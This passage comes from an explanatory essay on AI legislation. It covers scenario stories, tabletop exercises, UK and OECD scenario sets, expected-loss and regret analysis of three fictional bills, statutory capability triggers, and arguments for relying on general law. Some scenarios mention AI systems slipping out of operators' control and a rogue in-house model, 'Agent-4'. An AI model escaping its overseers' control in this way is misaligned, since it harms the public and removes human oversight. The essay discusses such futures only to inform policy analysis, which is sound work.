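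- The government could order a temporary pause on making frontier models more capable, including models that companies keep in-house.
- It could let development continue but require companies to spend, for example, 70 percent of their computing power on serving outside customers and 25 percent on safety research that they publish. That would leave 5 percent for making models more capable.
- It could let companies use AI for AI research only if the model finished training at least nine months earlier.
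- It could set a maximum level of existential risk, for example 1 percent a month, and have outside assessors judge whether each company stays below it.

The nine-month rule would have kept Agent-4 out of OpenBrain's research at the critical moment, but DeepCent, only two months behind, might then have taken the lead. The AI Futures Project estimates that the real American lead is four to eight months, but thinks China would need about a year to catch up if American developers stopped, because Chinese companies rely heavily on copying American models and methods. A domestic slowdown can work for a while if that estimate is right, but the rule could give China the lead within months if it's wrong. The group spent less than a week on these proposals and calls them tentative. It modelled how much some of them would slow progress, but it hasn't tested them in a story like *AI 2040*.

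Marsh's earlier post also asked Congress to create a joint select committee on AGI that would last two years and could subpoena company leaders. He thought the committee would help in most of the futures he considered. He could not decide about export controls on chips, because in some stories a larger American lead gets a reluctant China to negotiate, while in others it makes America less interested in a deal. The method is more credible because it sometimes leaves questions like this one open.

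### Stories from opponents of early regulation

Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a lawyer and former Federal Trade Commission (FTC) official, was using stories to test AI bills before the AI Futures Project named the practice. He came to it as a critic of AI safety legislation. In *Red Teaming AI Legislation*, Chilson (2024) examined SB 1047, a California bill that would have required developers of the largest models to take reasonable care to prevent "critical harms". AI companies hire "red teams" to deliberately misuse their models before release, and Chilson wanted people to test laws the same way. He complained that the bill's supporters imagined only cautious and reasonable officials enforcing it.

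His main story takes place in 2030. A security company sends out a faulty update that stops millions of Californian computers from starting. The failure causes $400 million in damage, and one woman suffers severe kidney damage when her home dialysis machine stops working. A subcontractor had checked the update with a tool built partly on a big developer's AI model. The prosecutor wants a famous case she can win, so she ignores the small subcontractor and goes after the developer. The bill's threshold for financial damage is $500 million, but another clause covers harms of "comparable severity". She argues that the accident itself shows that the developer was careless. The developer may well settle, even if it thinks it would win, because litigation is expensive.

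In another story, the officials in charge want to stop AI altogether. They open an investigation into a developer's safety plan as soon as it arrives and ask a court to halt development until the investigation ends. They also state in official guidance that releasing a model for anyone to download is always a failure to take reasonable care.

Chilson picked the most aggressive reading of every clause, as a red team should, so his stories show what the text would permit, not what would probably happen. But he had a real precedent in mind, the $5 billion Facebook paid the FTC after the firm Cambridge Analytica misused its users' data. Chilson thinks the agency could bring that case only because Facebook was already bound by detailed promises from an earlier settlement. His stories are also specific enough that a drafter could respond by deleting the "comparable severity" clause or stating that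 an accident alone does not prove carelessness.

Chilson looks for a story in which the law does harm, while the AI Futures Project looks for one in which it does good. If a single story is enough, almost any broadly worded law will fail Chilson's test and almost any law will pass the other. A legislator needs both stories, and needs to ask the same questions about leaving existing law unchanged.

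Dean Ball, another critic of SB 1047, writes out futures for a different purpose, to show the picture of advanced AI behind his policy views. Ball (2025) argued in *Where We Are Headed* that nobody can make sensible AI policy without such a picture, and that people who propose policies should explain theirs. He pictured companies filled with AI agents that carry out the chief executive's orders exactly, while young people struggle to find a first office job. Six months later, in *How I Approach AI Policy*, published in his newsletter Hyperdimensional, he extended the scenario into the 2030s. In this version, computers find promising new drugs every week, but Americans don't get them because the Food and Drug Administration has a record backlog, and a Californian drug company threatens to move to the United Arab Emirates. Eventually companies run almost entirely by AI outcompete the ones that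 still depend on people.

Ball acts on some of these beliefs in his own life, but he wouldn't base burdensome laws on most of them, because he demands much more confidence before recommending a policy that could affect millions of people. He opposed SB 1047 because he wasn't sure enough about when dangerous models would arrive or what the danger would be, and he said publicly that he would reconsider if models learned to reflect and correct their own mistakes. OpenAI's o1 model convinced him that they had, and a year later he supported a successor bill, SB 53. Ball uses a written future to explain his motives and to decide what evidence would change his mind, but he doesn't think it can justify a law by itself.

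### Letting players write the story

Someone who writes a story alone has to play every part, including opponents of her own proposal, and she may go easy on the proposal. In a tabletop exercise, different people play the parts. A facilitator describes a starting situation, the players say what their characters do, and the facilitator works out the result and moves the story to a later date. The AI Futures Project, which runs such exercises, says the resulting stories are roughly in equilibrium because each player pursues the goals of an assigned role.

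Researchers from Cambridge, Oxford and Wichita State designed one such game so that decision-makers could "stress-test their assumptions", according to *Intelligence Rising*, a page from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. Gruetzemacher and Avin (2025) describe it as a strategic simulation game. Players act for governments such as the United States and China, or for developers such as Microsoft and Baidu, as they race to build advanced AI. In RAND's "Day After AGI" exercises, players act as a National Security Council committee that must recommend a response to a sudden AI crisis.

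These exercises are mostly about strategy, but the same format could be used to test a bill. One player could run the agency that approves frontier models, with 30 testers and a fixed budget, while another runs a developer and gets points for staying ahead. Within the first few turns, the developer would probably try keeping its best model in-house. A single game produces only one story, though, and the players can only guess how a real president or chief executive would behave.

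The people in charge also have to believe the result of the exercise. Kokotajlo's favourite example is the Battle of Midway in 1942. In his telling, the Japanese navy tested its plan in a war game beforehand, and the officer playing the Americans placed his fleet to the north and destroyed the Japanese one. The planners dismissed the result because they believed the Americans didn't know they were coming, but the Americans did know, and they did what the officer had done.

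### What the test costs

A story follows one path, which makes it awkward to express doubt. A writer can't say that the United States nationalizes AI "with 38% probability" and then continue the plot. Readers also can't tell which details the argument depends on, and may spend time disputing one that doesn't matter. The AI Futures Project uses footnotes and supplements to deal with this, but they lengthen an already long document. A busy legislator would rather have a list of main points, and the group suggests providing one along with the story.

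Someone who has described a future in detail may also feel more certain about it while still being confused about the parts she skipped. The essay recommends having outside reviewers who can find those parts. According to the essay, the biggest danger may be getting too attached to one scenario, since even a forecaster's best guess may not be very likely.

For these reasons they don't treat passing the test as proof that a policy is good. They compare it to bidding for a building contract. A city rejects bidders who can't produce a blueprint, a cost estimate and calculations showing that the building will stand up, but it doesn't hire a firm just because it sent in a blueprint. The authors also want a policy to work in many plausible futures besides the one in its story. A one-page story is enough to start with, so almost any legislative office can run the test.

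## The case for planning across many futures

A bill can do well in one detailed story and badly in the world that actually arrives. Scenario planners therefore prepare for several futures without choosing one as the forecast. Researchers at RAND, where Herman Kahn wrote his early scenarios, have recently made the case for doing this with AI. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, reviewed the methods people use to estimate when AGI will arrive. They judged the methods too immature to support a particular date, and advised policymakers to ask how to prepare for a range of AI futures instead. (Language models wrote most of the report's prose, while the researchers directed, checked and revised it.)

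The approach comes from defence planners, who work out a response to a war over Taiwan even if they disagree about how likely one is. They look for events that are plausible, would have serious consequences, and would be hard to handle without preparation. Sarma and colleagues want government agencies to add AI futures to the contingencies they plan for, including some with very fast progress. They say planning for a difficult future often produces tools that also help in easier ones.

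RAND's "Day After AGI" exercises are a small version of planning across many futures. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes each scenario as both a sudden crisis and a signpost on the way to a world transformed by AI. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026), written after a later series of exercises, lists capabilities the government could build in advance, such as better early warning of biological threats, and suggests "playbooks" for using them.

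The analogy with defence works less well for statutes. The Pentagon can keep a plan for Taiwan unused for thirty years, which requires little beyond the planners' time, but an approval law binds companies from the day it takes effect, whether or not the dangerous future arrives. Congress can partly avoid this problem by passing a law whose strictest duties start only after a trigger, an observable event that the law specifies in advance.

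Sarma and colleagues take seriously the argument for preparing for the worst straight away, but they don't accept it as it stands. The argument is that if transformative AI arrives in the early 2030s and nobody is ready, the harm could be severe, whereas if it arrives in 2050, the government has only bought its testing laboratories and expertise too early. But premature rules can also do harm. They can favour large companies that can afford to comply, obstruct defensive uses of AI, and discourage research, a loss nobody will ever be able to measure. The argument can also justify almost any precaution, because someone can always point to a possible catastrophe.

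Sarma and colleagues look for robust options, such as technical expertise inside government, the ability to test AI systems, and forums for talking to other countries. Strict near-term safety requirements, by contrast, make sense only if dangerous AI is close, and waiting to see what happens to jobs makes sense only if it isn't. Governments can still adopt such policies, but Sarma and colleagues want them to state the assumption and revisit it as evidence comes in. Another RAND proposal, *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026), tries to build a whole strategy from robust measures. Its aim is to avoid disaster on the way to advanced AI, whatever course the technology takes, rather than to win the race or slow it down.

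Lawyers have adopted a similar aim. In *Future frontiers for research in law and AI*, O'Keefe, Maas and Tay (2025) write that the Institute for Law and AI, a research organisation, wants its proposals to suit "a wide variety of worldviews and technological trajectories". For example, they suggest research into procedures that would let legislatures close loopholes quickly. AI may find and exploit gaps in the law faster than people do, and such procedures would be useful whether AI progresses slowly or quickly.

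O'Keefe and colleagues also want proposals to be ambitious, but ambitious proposals are less likely to suit everyone. Nearly everybody can accept a government testing laboratory, partly because it doesn't stop anyone from doing anything. Even the laboratory may not be robust in every future. Sarma and colleagues admit that if AGI arrives within a few years, as some company leaders expect, many of the preparations they recommend won't be ready in time.

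### How the British government built five futures

In June 2026, the UK's Government Office for Science (GO-Science) published *AI Scenarios 2030*, which describes five futures for AI so that officials in any department could test their policies against the same set. The report updates a set that GO-Science built in 2023 with help from more than 70 experts.

The builders started by choosing the "critical uncertainties", factors that matter a great deal and are hard to predict. A factor whose outcome is already clear belongs in every future. In 2026 they settled on six: how capable AI becomes, how widely companies and countries share access to the best systems, how secure the systems are, how much people use them, how many workers they replace, and how far countries cooperate. The 2023 set had five because it counted the replacement of workers as part of how much people use AI. The builders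 separated the two because a country could use AI everywhere and still keep most people in work.

They then gave each uncertainty a scale from 1 to 5, running between two plausible extremes for 2030. The extremes are relative, so even a 1 for capability means AI substantially better than today's.

Combining the uncertainties produces far too many futures to write up. In 2023, five uncertainties with two extremes each gave 32 combinations. The team checked every outcome against every other and dropped combinations whose outcomes didn't make sense together, which left 13. Experts then voted for the five they thought most diverse and informative. Using six uncertainties and all five points on each scale would give 15,625 combinations, so a set like this leaves out nearly all possible futures. A simpler method in GO-Science's *The Futures Toolkit* (2024) crosses only two uncertainties to make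 a grid of four futures.

The last step in building the set was to write each chosen combination as a short account of the world in 2030. The five futures have these scores:

| Future | Capability | Shared access | Security | Adoption | Workers replaced | Cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Open Frontier | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Augmented Growth | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
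| Transformation Economy | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Take-Off | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

Slow Burn and Open Frontier have equally capable AI, but Open Frontier is much more dangerous. In that future, models that anyone can download have almost caught up with the best private ones. Criminals use them for cyberattacks that run for weeks, and operators occasionally lose control of a system altogether. A legislator who thinks only about the speed of progress would miss this possibility.

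GO-Science left UK government action out of all five futures so that officials can add a policy and see what changes. An American legislator can't use them in quite the same way, because they include actions by the US government. In Take-Off, for example, the leading American companies have merged into a partnership with the government. She would have to remove or rewrite such events before testing a bill that might prevent them.

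*The Futures Toolkit* also explains how to run the test. Each future goes to a separate group, which reads a one-page description of it and decides whether each policy option is robust, redundant or in need of modification. The groups cannot change their future to make a policy work better. Options that work in every future can go ahead, and options that work in none need a rethink. Those that work only in some can become contingency plans. GO-Science calls a single workshop "rough and ready" and expects complicated policies to need several workshops.

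Suppose the groups test a law that requires approval before public release. In Augmented Growth, where allied countries already share safety standards, the law might work roughly as intended. In Open Frontier, most of the world outside the United States and Europe uses Chinese models, and an American approval requirement would do little about criminals who download them. In Take-Off, the government partnership uses its best system for many months before the public gets it, so the law would have to cover internal use. The groups would probably write "modify" in the boxes for Open Frontier and Take-Off.

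Another set of scenarios, from the OECD, varies mainly the pace of progress. In *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues (2026) describe futures in which progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. They gave no probabilities, and wrote that the evidence was too weak to discount any of the four. GO-Science likewise put probabilities outside the scope of its work. The OECD analysis uses information only up to October 2025, and in its stalled future AI stays at about the level it had reached by then. Models have already passed that level, so a scenario set for AI can need revising within a year.

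### Three laws in three futures

Words like "robust" and "modify" don't show how much an option loses when it goes wrong. Planners can fill the grid with numbers instead. Suppose Congress has three options:

- It could rely on liability alone, so that developers pay for harm after it happens.
- It could make developers report what their models can do, with triggers that bring in stricter duties if the models become dangerous.
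- It could require approval before release.

An analyst considers three futures and scores the total loss in each from 0 to 100, counting both the harm from AI and the cost of the law. The numbers are fictional.

| Loss | Gradual progress | Fast progress, serious misuse | Fast progress, loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liability only | 5 | 50 | 90 |
| Reporting with triggers | 15 | 25 | 50 |
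| Approval before release | 40 | 20 | 30 |

Liability does almost no harm if progress is gradual, but it does badly if courts have to deal with a disaster after it happens. Approval does a lot of harm under gradual progress because it delays many useful products for little benefit. It still loses 30 points if developers lose control of their systems, because the agency's tests may miss the problem, or the failure may happen before anyone applies for approval.

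One way to choose is to multiply each loss by the probability of that future and add up the results, which gives the expected loss. A senator who expects gradual progress might put the probabilities at 80, 15 and 5 percent:

- Liability: 0.8 × 5 + 0.15 × 50 + 0.05 × 90 = 16
- Reporting: 0.8 × 15 + 0.15 × 25 + 0.05 × 50 = 18.25
- Approval: 0.8 × 40 + 0.15 × 20 + 0.05 × 30 = 36.5

She should vote for liability. A colleague who is much more worried might say 20, 40 and 40 percent:

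- Liability: 0.2 × 5 + 0.4 × 50 + 0.4 × 90 = 57
- Reporting: 0.2 × 15 + 0.4 × 25 + 0.4 × 50 = 33
- Approval: 0.2 × 40 + 0.4 × 20 + 0.4 × 30 = 28

He should vote for approval. The two senators agree about what each law would do in each future and disagree only about which future is coming.

They could instead compare the options by regret, which is how much worse an option turns out in a given future than the best option for that future. Under gradual progress the best option is liability, with a loss of 5, so approval has a regret of 40 − 5 = 35. The other regrets follow in the same way:

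| Regret | Gradual progress | Serious misuse | Loss of control | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liability only | 0 | 30 | 60 | 60 |
| Reporting with triggers | 10 | 5 | 20 | 20 |
| Approval before release | 35 | 0 | 0 | 35 |

Reporting is not the best option in any of the three futures, but it is never more than 20 points worse than the best. A lawmaker who wants to minimize her largest regret would choose it, and she can do so without estimating how likely each future is.

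The table assumes that the choice of law doesn't affect which future arrives. That may be roughly true for a small country, but the US Congress could well make loss of control more or less likely. Sarma and colleagues complain that forecasts usually ignore this. Telling a policymaker that an event has a 20 percent chance doesn't help her much if she can't see how her decision would change the figure. To fix the table, the analyst would need a separate set of probabilities for each law. These are conditional forecasts, which are harder to make.

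### Whether likelihood should count

People who weight futures by probability think the regret rule ignores useful information, because it gives loss of control the same influence whether its chance is 40 percent or one in a million. The first senator might accept reporting as insurance, since it adds only 2.25 points to her expected loss. But if she were 99 percent sure of gradual progress and split the rest evenly, reporting would have almost three times the expected loss of liability, and she would still have to choose it under the regret rule.

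Robert Lempert, a RAND researcher who has spent much of his career on climate and water policy, thinks planners often have no probabilities worth using. He works on decisions under "deep uncertainty", where experts can't agree on how a system works or how likely its possible outcomes are. Lempert (2025), in *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty*, warns that seeking predictions can be counterproductive, and sometimes dangerous, for problems like climate change. His method, robust decision-making, starts with a plan instead of a forecast. Analysts simulate the plan in hundreds or thousands of futures and look for conditions common to its failures. They then change the plan to deal with those conditions and simulate it again. A water agency might learn that its plan fails only if rainfall drops by a tenth while demand also grows quickly, and then discuss how seriously to take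 that combination.

This method often goes with a rule called "robust satisficing", which means choosing an option that does well enough across a wide range of futures. *Tough enough?*, by the philosophers Andreas Mogensen and David Thorstad (2020), discusses two challenges to the rule. First, it may seem sensible only because people rely, without saying so, on the probabilities they claim to do without. For example, nobody tests an AI law against an alien invasion, because that future seems too unlikely. Second, it is unclear why anyone should settle for an option that is good enough when a rule could take robustness into account and still look for the best.

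Whether a law is "good enough" also depends on the largest loss senators will tolerate. If they accept a loss of up to 50 points in every future, both reporting and approval qualify. With a limit of 40 only approval does, and with a limit of 30 nothing does. Approval has the smallest worst loss, at 40 points, compared with 50 for reporting and 90 for liability. A cautious lawmaker could therefore call approval robust because of its losses, or reporting robust because of its regrets.

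Regret has an odder defect, which is that adding a losing option can change which of the others wins. Suppose someone adds a fourth bill that bans all new frontier models, with losses of 80, 10 and 5. The ban's largest regret is 75, so it doesn't win. But it does so well in the two fast futures that it raises the other options' regret there. The largest regret for reporting rises from 20 to 45, while approval's stays at 35, so approval now wins. A senator could therefore change the result by proposing a bill that nobody intends to pass. Expected loss doesn't have this problem, because adding an option doesn't change the others' scores.

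The two approaches work better together if the analyst leaves the probabilities until last and asks which ones would change the answer. If the two fast futures are equally likely, reporting has the lowest expected loss when the chance of gradual progress is between about 33 and 76 percent. Liability has the lowest expected loss above that range, and approval has the lowest below it. The senators then only have to decide whether the chance falls within that range, without agreeing on an exact figure.

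This also suggests why robust options may do well in politics. Suppose a third senator gives gradual progress a 50 percent chance and each fast future 25 percent. She ranks reporting first, with an expected loss of 26.25, against 32.5 for approval and 37.5 for liability. The worried senator joins her in choosing reporting over liability, and the optimistic senator joins her in choosing it over approval. Reporting therefore beats each rival by two votes to one, although only she ranks it first. In *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration*, Lempert treats deliberation between experts, decision-makers and the public as part of reaching a robust solution, and he hopes the method can repair their "fractured conversations".

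### How the choice of futures brings probability back

Critics object that somebody has to choose the futures, and that this choice is a judgement about probability. Leaving a future out has the same effect on a decision as giving it a probability of zero. GO-Science published no likelihoods, but in 2023 its team dropped 19 of the 32 combinations as implausible or incoherent.

When Britain's health department used the 2026 set, for example, it took advanced AI as given because it wanted to study how the health system would use it. It kept Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off and left out Slow Burn and Open Frontier, the two futures in which progress slows. This may be reasonable for hospital planning, but a legislature that did the same could decide the result in advance. If the analyst removes gradual progress from the loss table, approval is the best option in both remaining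 futures, so its regret falls to zero and it beats reporting.

One defender of the approach, commenting under the web forum post *Model based policy analysis under deep uncertainty*, accepts that scenario choice can be arbitrary but points to research on how to discover the relevant scenarios. Lempert's simulations discover them by searching for the conditions under which a plan fails. The analyst still has to decide how far each quantity can vary, but she doesn't have to pick a handful of scenarios at the start.

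Planners can also choose futures because they differ from one another. *The future of AI*, from the European think tank CFG, describes five futures ranging from a new "AI winter", in which progress stalls, to an intelligence explosion. CFG says it chose them for diversity as well as plausibility. In a varied set, the futures are less likely to all be slight variations on the present. Lempert (2019), in *Bezos World or Levelers*, complained that much of the debate on AI policy is only about extrapolating current trends and managing their "rough edges".

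The critics are right that nobody can build a scenario set without some view about likelihood. But deciding that a future is plausible enough to include takes much less knowledge than deciding whether its chance is 5 or 15 percent, and people who would never agree on the percentage can often agree to include it. Analysts can also check how much the choice of futures matters by removing one at a time. In the loss table, reporting still has the smallest regret if either of the fast futures is removed, but not if gradual progress is removed. The senators should therefore focus their debate on whether gradual progress is plausible.

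### Writing a trigger into a statute

Sarma and colleagues give two examples of triggers that should make officials reconsider any plan that assumes AGI is far away. The first is that AI systems can complete software projects lasting several weeks by themselves, and the second is that they substantially automate more than half of AI research. A trigger in a statute has to be more exact than these, because companies and courts must be able to tell whether it has happened.

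For the reporting option, Congress might require every developer that spends more than $500 million a year on computing to test its strongest model each quarter, even if it uses that model only in-house, and to send the results to CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre. CAISI would publish a finding if a model could complete, at least half the time and without help, software projects that would take a skilled programmer three weeks. Starting 30 days after the finding, the developer would need approval to use that model in its own research. The approval requirement would end after two years unless CAISI renewed the finding.

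American law already has triggers of this type. In 1892 the Supreme Court upheld a tariff law that required the president to suspend duty-free imports from a country once he found that it taxed American goods unfairly. A programme that Congress created in 1970 lets unemployed workers in a state get extra weeks of benefits when the state's insured unemployment rate reaches 5 percent and is at least 120 percent of its average for the same period in the previous two years.

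Choosing what to measure is harder for AI. After OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, several authors and policymakers proposed requiring approval for any model trained with more than a certain amount of computation. Governments could monitor such training fairly easily, because the best models needed a few enormous data centres. O'Keefe and colleagues explain how changes in the way developers made powerful models then undermined the idea. Developers got better at spreading training across many sites, and "reasoning" models gained much of their ability in ways that needed less centralised computation.

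Measuring what a model can do avoids this problem, but tests become less useful over time. Sarma and colleagues describe MMLU, an exam in 57 subjects on which human experts score about 90 percent. GPT-3 scored about 43 percent in 2020, and GPT-4 scored 86.4 percent in 2023. Models may also score higher partly because they saw the questions in training. A statute should therefore name the ability that worries Congress and let the agency replace the test.

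Evaluators need access and independence. Developers usually want high scores, but a developer hoping to avoid needing approval would want a low score on this test, so it shouldn't be the only one to run it. The share of AI research that AI performs would be even harder to use as a trigger, because the evidence is inside the companies. Sarma and colleagues note that a company may not want to be the only one to collect or share such figures, for fear of competitors and regulators. If the law required companies to report these figures from the start, the agency could tell when the trigger had been met.

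A trigger also has to come early enough. For security, Sarma and colleagues would respond when a capability first appears, since a model that can help design a dangerous pathogen is a concern even before anyone sells it. For jobs, they would let governments respond to measured unemployment and wages, as long as those governments build the benefit systems years ahead. Annual checks may be too slow in either case. According to GO-Science, the length of software tasks that the best models could complete about half the time rose from roughly 4 minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026. At that rate, it grows about fifteenfold between annual reviews.

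Sarma and colleagues want explicit triggers for reassessment, but they advise against "trip wires" that set off a response automatically. AI has already passed professional exams and other milestones that once seemed remarkable, and policy didn't change much. They conclude that thresholds are hard to specify in advance and that the right response depends on circumstances nobody can fully foresee. This is a good reason not to let a test score shut down a company. But no law required anyone to act when AI passed those exams, so the lack of a response could equally support binding triggers. Congress could make the new duty start by default and let the agency suspend it within 30 days if it publishes its reasons, so officials could correct a false alarm but would have to explain ignoring a real one.

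The rule for ending a duty needs as much care as the rule for starting it. Extra unemployment benefits in many states depended on unemployment being 20 percent above its level in the previous two years. After the 2008 financial crisis, unemployment stayed high for so long that it no longer met this test. Workers were about to lose the extra benefits while jobs were still scarce, so Congress had to let states look back three years instead. An AI law that measured danger by how fast models were improving would have the same flaw, because its duties would lapse if progress levelled off after the models had become dangerous.

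## The case for general law and against legislating from forecasts

A trigger still depends on a forecast, because somebody has to decide in advance which ability will be dangerous and what a company must do once a model has it. Defenders of general law would rather Congress didn't try to make such forecasts. In *Law Proofing the Future*, Gregory Dickinson (2026), who teaches law at the University of Nebraska, argues that most of the law a new technology needs is in force before the technology exists. Careless people already have to pay for the injuries they cause, and fraud is illegal whether someone commits it by letter or with a chatbot. Dickinson doesn't rule out new legislation, but he wants it to be rare, modest and general. He would reject the approval law because he thinks nobody should need permission to try something new.

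### Wonder, fear and legislation

According to Dickinson, people tend to admire a new technology, then fear it, and then demand laws against it. The Catholic Church at first welcomed the printing press as a "divine art". After Protestant reformers used it to spread Martin Luther's ideas across Europe, the Church began to require papal permission for new books and published an index of forbidden ones. The English Crown had always punished people who wrote against it, but by the time officials traced a seditious pamphlet, many copies could be in circulation. So the Crown began to license printers and require censors to approve books before publication.

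The Crown's reasoning is uncomfortably close to a modern argument for approving AI models before release, which is that nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it. But the Church and the Crown correctly predicted what printing would do to their authority. Their goal of protecting their own power is what looks bad today. The case therefore gives us more reason to examine lawmakers' goals than to distrust their predictions.

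Elevators are a closer match for AI safety because early ones killed people. In 1854 Elisha Otis demonstrated his safety brake in New York by having an assistant cut the rope while he stood on a platform high above a crowd. Three years later a New York department store installed the first passenger elevator, then removed it because customers refused to ride it. When accidents reached the courts, judges mostly applied their usual test of whether the owner had taken reasonable care. An owner could not win just by showing that he had followed the trade's common practice.

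Legislatures then passed much more detailed rules. Many states barred anyone under 18 from operating an elevator faster than 200 feet a minute, a little over two miles an hour. Minnesota required licensed operators, but only in cities of more than 50,000 people. New York stopped women from operating elevators before seven in the morning, and some women complained that the real purpose was to give their jobs to men.

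Dickinson doesn't show that elevators would have become as safe without legislation. Other statutes of the period required safety clutches and automatic doors, and he doesn't estimate how many deaths they prevented. He also picks technologies whose critics look foolish in hindsight. The poisonous strep medicine of 1937 would have been a harder case for him. Federal officials had the power to seize the remaining bottles only because the company had called the product an "elixir", which falsely implied that it contained alcohol, rather than a "solution".

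### How existing law reaches AI

ChatGPT once told users, falsely, that an Australian mayor named Brian Hood had been to prison for bribery. Dickinson, drawing on the legal scholar Eugene Volokh, explains that defamation law can apply even though no person wrote that sentence, because liability depends on whether the defendant published a false and damaging statement and was at fault. A company can be at fault for designing its machine badly, or for leaving a statement in place after someone complains. Dickinson cites a 1983 Georgia libel case about a telephone directory that printed a repair shop's slogan as "Get it in rear" instead of "Get it in gear".

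Accidents are harder for general law to handle. If a self-driving car swerves to avoid an obstacle that isn't there, the injured person may be unable to find a mistake in the software. A court could leave the loss with her and her insurer, or make the manufacturer pay without proof of fault. It could also use *res ipsa loquitur*, an old doctrine that lets a court infer carelessness from an accident that ordinarily doesn't happen without it. In 2013 a federal court allowed a claim against Toyota over sudden acceleration to proceed, although the plaintiff's expert couldn't identify the exact bug.

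Dickinson also describes a proposal by the law professor Mihailis Diamantis that an AI should count as acting reasonably if it causes less harm than the weighted average for all humans and AIs doing the same task. Suppose human drivers cause 10 crashes per million trips, existing AI drivers cause 2, and the weights are their shares of all trips. While humans make 90 percent of trips, the average is 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 2 = 9.2, so a new AI that causes 5 crashes counts as reasonable. Once AI makes 90 percent of trips, the average falls to 2.8 and the same system counts as negligent. The standard tightens as the technology improves, without legislators having to predict when that will happen.

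Other general laws already apply. The Federal Trade Commission Act bans deceptive practices, such as a fake countdown timer on a shopping site. Justin Curl's *AI Policy and the Legal System* adds antitrust, copyright and antidiscrimination law, and lists cases such as *Raine v. OpenAI*, which concerns psychological harm. *Distinguishing Predictive and Generative AI in Regulation* (Selbst and Venkatasubramanian, 2025) points out that regulators had applied sector-specific rules to automated decisions about jobs, credit and housing for years before ChatGPT.

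This part of Dickinson's argument is strong, and it counts against any bill that bans something already illegal. It works best for harms like these, where an identifiable victim can go to court.

### What lawmakers cannot know

Dickinson's deeper objection comes from the economist Friedrich Hayek, who argued in 1937, and more fully in 1945, that no central authority can gather the knowledge it needs to direct a society well. An expert committee can collect the scientific part of that knowledge, but the rest concerns particular people and places and exists only in scattered, often contradictory pieces.

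A legislature that wants to regulate self-driving cars can in principle find out how the sensors work. But it would also need to know how much risk each person will accept for a quicker journey, and how local roads and weather affect the cars. Some of this information doesn't exist until someone has to make a choice. Dickinson writes that he didn't know how much fire insurance he wanted until he bought a house. He thinks better data and better AI don't solve this problem, because nobody can collect preferences that people haven't formed yet.

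Lawmakers may be unable to settle even the scientific questions. People have studied alcohol for at least a century, yet in 2025 a draft federal report linked one drink a day to a higher risk of several diseases, while a National Academies review associated moderate drinking with a lower overall death rate. Dickinson questions whether lawmakers can write wise laws about generative AI when experts still disagree about wine.

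Hayek concluded that law should consist of abstract rules that apply to an unknown number of people and cases, without aiming at a particular result. This is almost the opposite of the New Haven School's advice to begin with a list of results.

The argument shows that Congress cannot find the best possible AI law, but Congress rarely needs the best one. It can set a useful speed limit without knowing how much each driver values her time. The most important facts about frontier AI are also less scattered than those in Hayek's examples. A handful of developers can test whether a model can help someone design a pathogen, and the answer doesn't depend on local conditions.

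Hayek's point is stronger when applied to the losses a law causes. In the fictional loss table for three AI laws, the approval law lost 40 points under gradual progress, mostly because it delayed useful products. A real analyst would have to guess that number, since nobody can survey the customers of a product that a company decided not to build. Hayek did accept, though, that judge-made law sometimes develops in a bad direction and that a legislature then has to correct it.

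### Capture by large companies

Legislators who don't understand AI will ask people who do, and most of those people work for the companies the legislators want to regulate. Dickinson relies on the economist George Stigler, who argued in 1971 that industries usually acquire their own regulation and shape it for their benefit. A new rule may be worth billions to a large company and a few dollars to each voter, so the company puts far more effort into influencing it than voters do.

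His main illustration is California's 2018 privacy law. A wealthy property developer was paying for a ballot initiative on privacy, and legislators hurried to pass their own bill before voters could approve the initiative. Lobbyists helped soften the bill. The state's own assessment then warned that small firms would probably bear a disproportionate share of the compliance costs. Mississippi's law requiring social media sites to check users' ages led the small platform Bluesky to stop operating in the state.

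Dickinson concedes that the California law gave users real new rights, so capture weakened the law but didn't make it worthless. Companies can also lobby Congress to leave the law alone, and a defender of general law has to count that as capture too. Dickinson accuses supporters of regulation of the "nirvana fallacy", the economist Harold Demsetz's term for comparing an imperfect present with an ideal no real institution could deliver. Someone who compares a captured agency with an ideal court makes the same mistake. In real courts, large companies can afford better lawyers and longer lawsuits than the people they injure.

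### Rules that harden, and the anti-hacking law of 1986

A rule can go out of date even if no interest group has captured it. Before a federal agency changes a regulation, it usually has to analyse the costs, answer public comments and prepare for lawsuits, so it may put off the change for years. Scholars call this ossification. Dickinson therefore prefers standards, such as "take reasonable care", to rules that name a particular technology or number. A standard leaves the details to a later judge who knows the facts.

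After GPT-4, lawmakers proposed thresholds for computing power, but developers found other ways to make models more powerful, which supports his argument. But people also need to know what the law requires before they act. From 1995 to 1998, Montana had no numerical daytime speed limit for cars on many highways and told motorists to drive at a reasonable speed. That rule ended after the state's supreme court held that it was too vague.

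Dickinson's longest case study is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which Congress passed in 1986 to catch hackers. The Act punished people who used sensitive computers, mainly the government's, without authorization or in a way that "exceeds authorized access". In 1996 Congress extended it to practically every machine connected to the internet. The amended Act also let private parties sue.

As computers became ordinary office equipment, the Act's old wording began to cover everyday conduct. An employee who checked her private email at work, against company policy, had arguably exceeded her authorized access and committed a federal crime. Businesses used the Act in workplace disputes, and prosecutors could use it to charge nearly any misconduct involving a computer.

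Federal courts disagreed for years about how far the Act went, until the Supreme Court settled the main question in 2021 in *Van Buren v. United States*. A police officer had searched a licence-plate database for private reasons, although his department allowed him to use it only for work. By six votes to three, the Court held that he hadn't broken the Act, because he was entitled to obtain the information and had only misused it. The majority observed that the government's reading would make it a crime to embellish an online dating profile.

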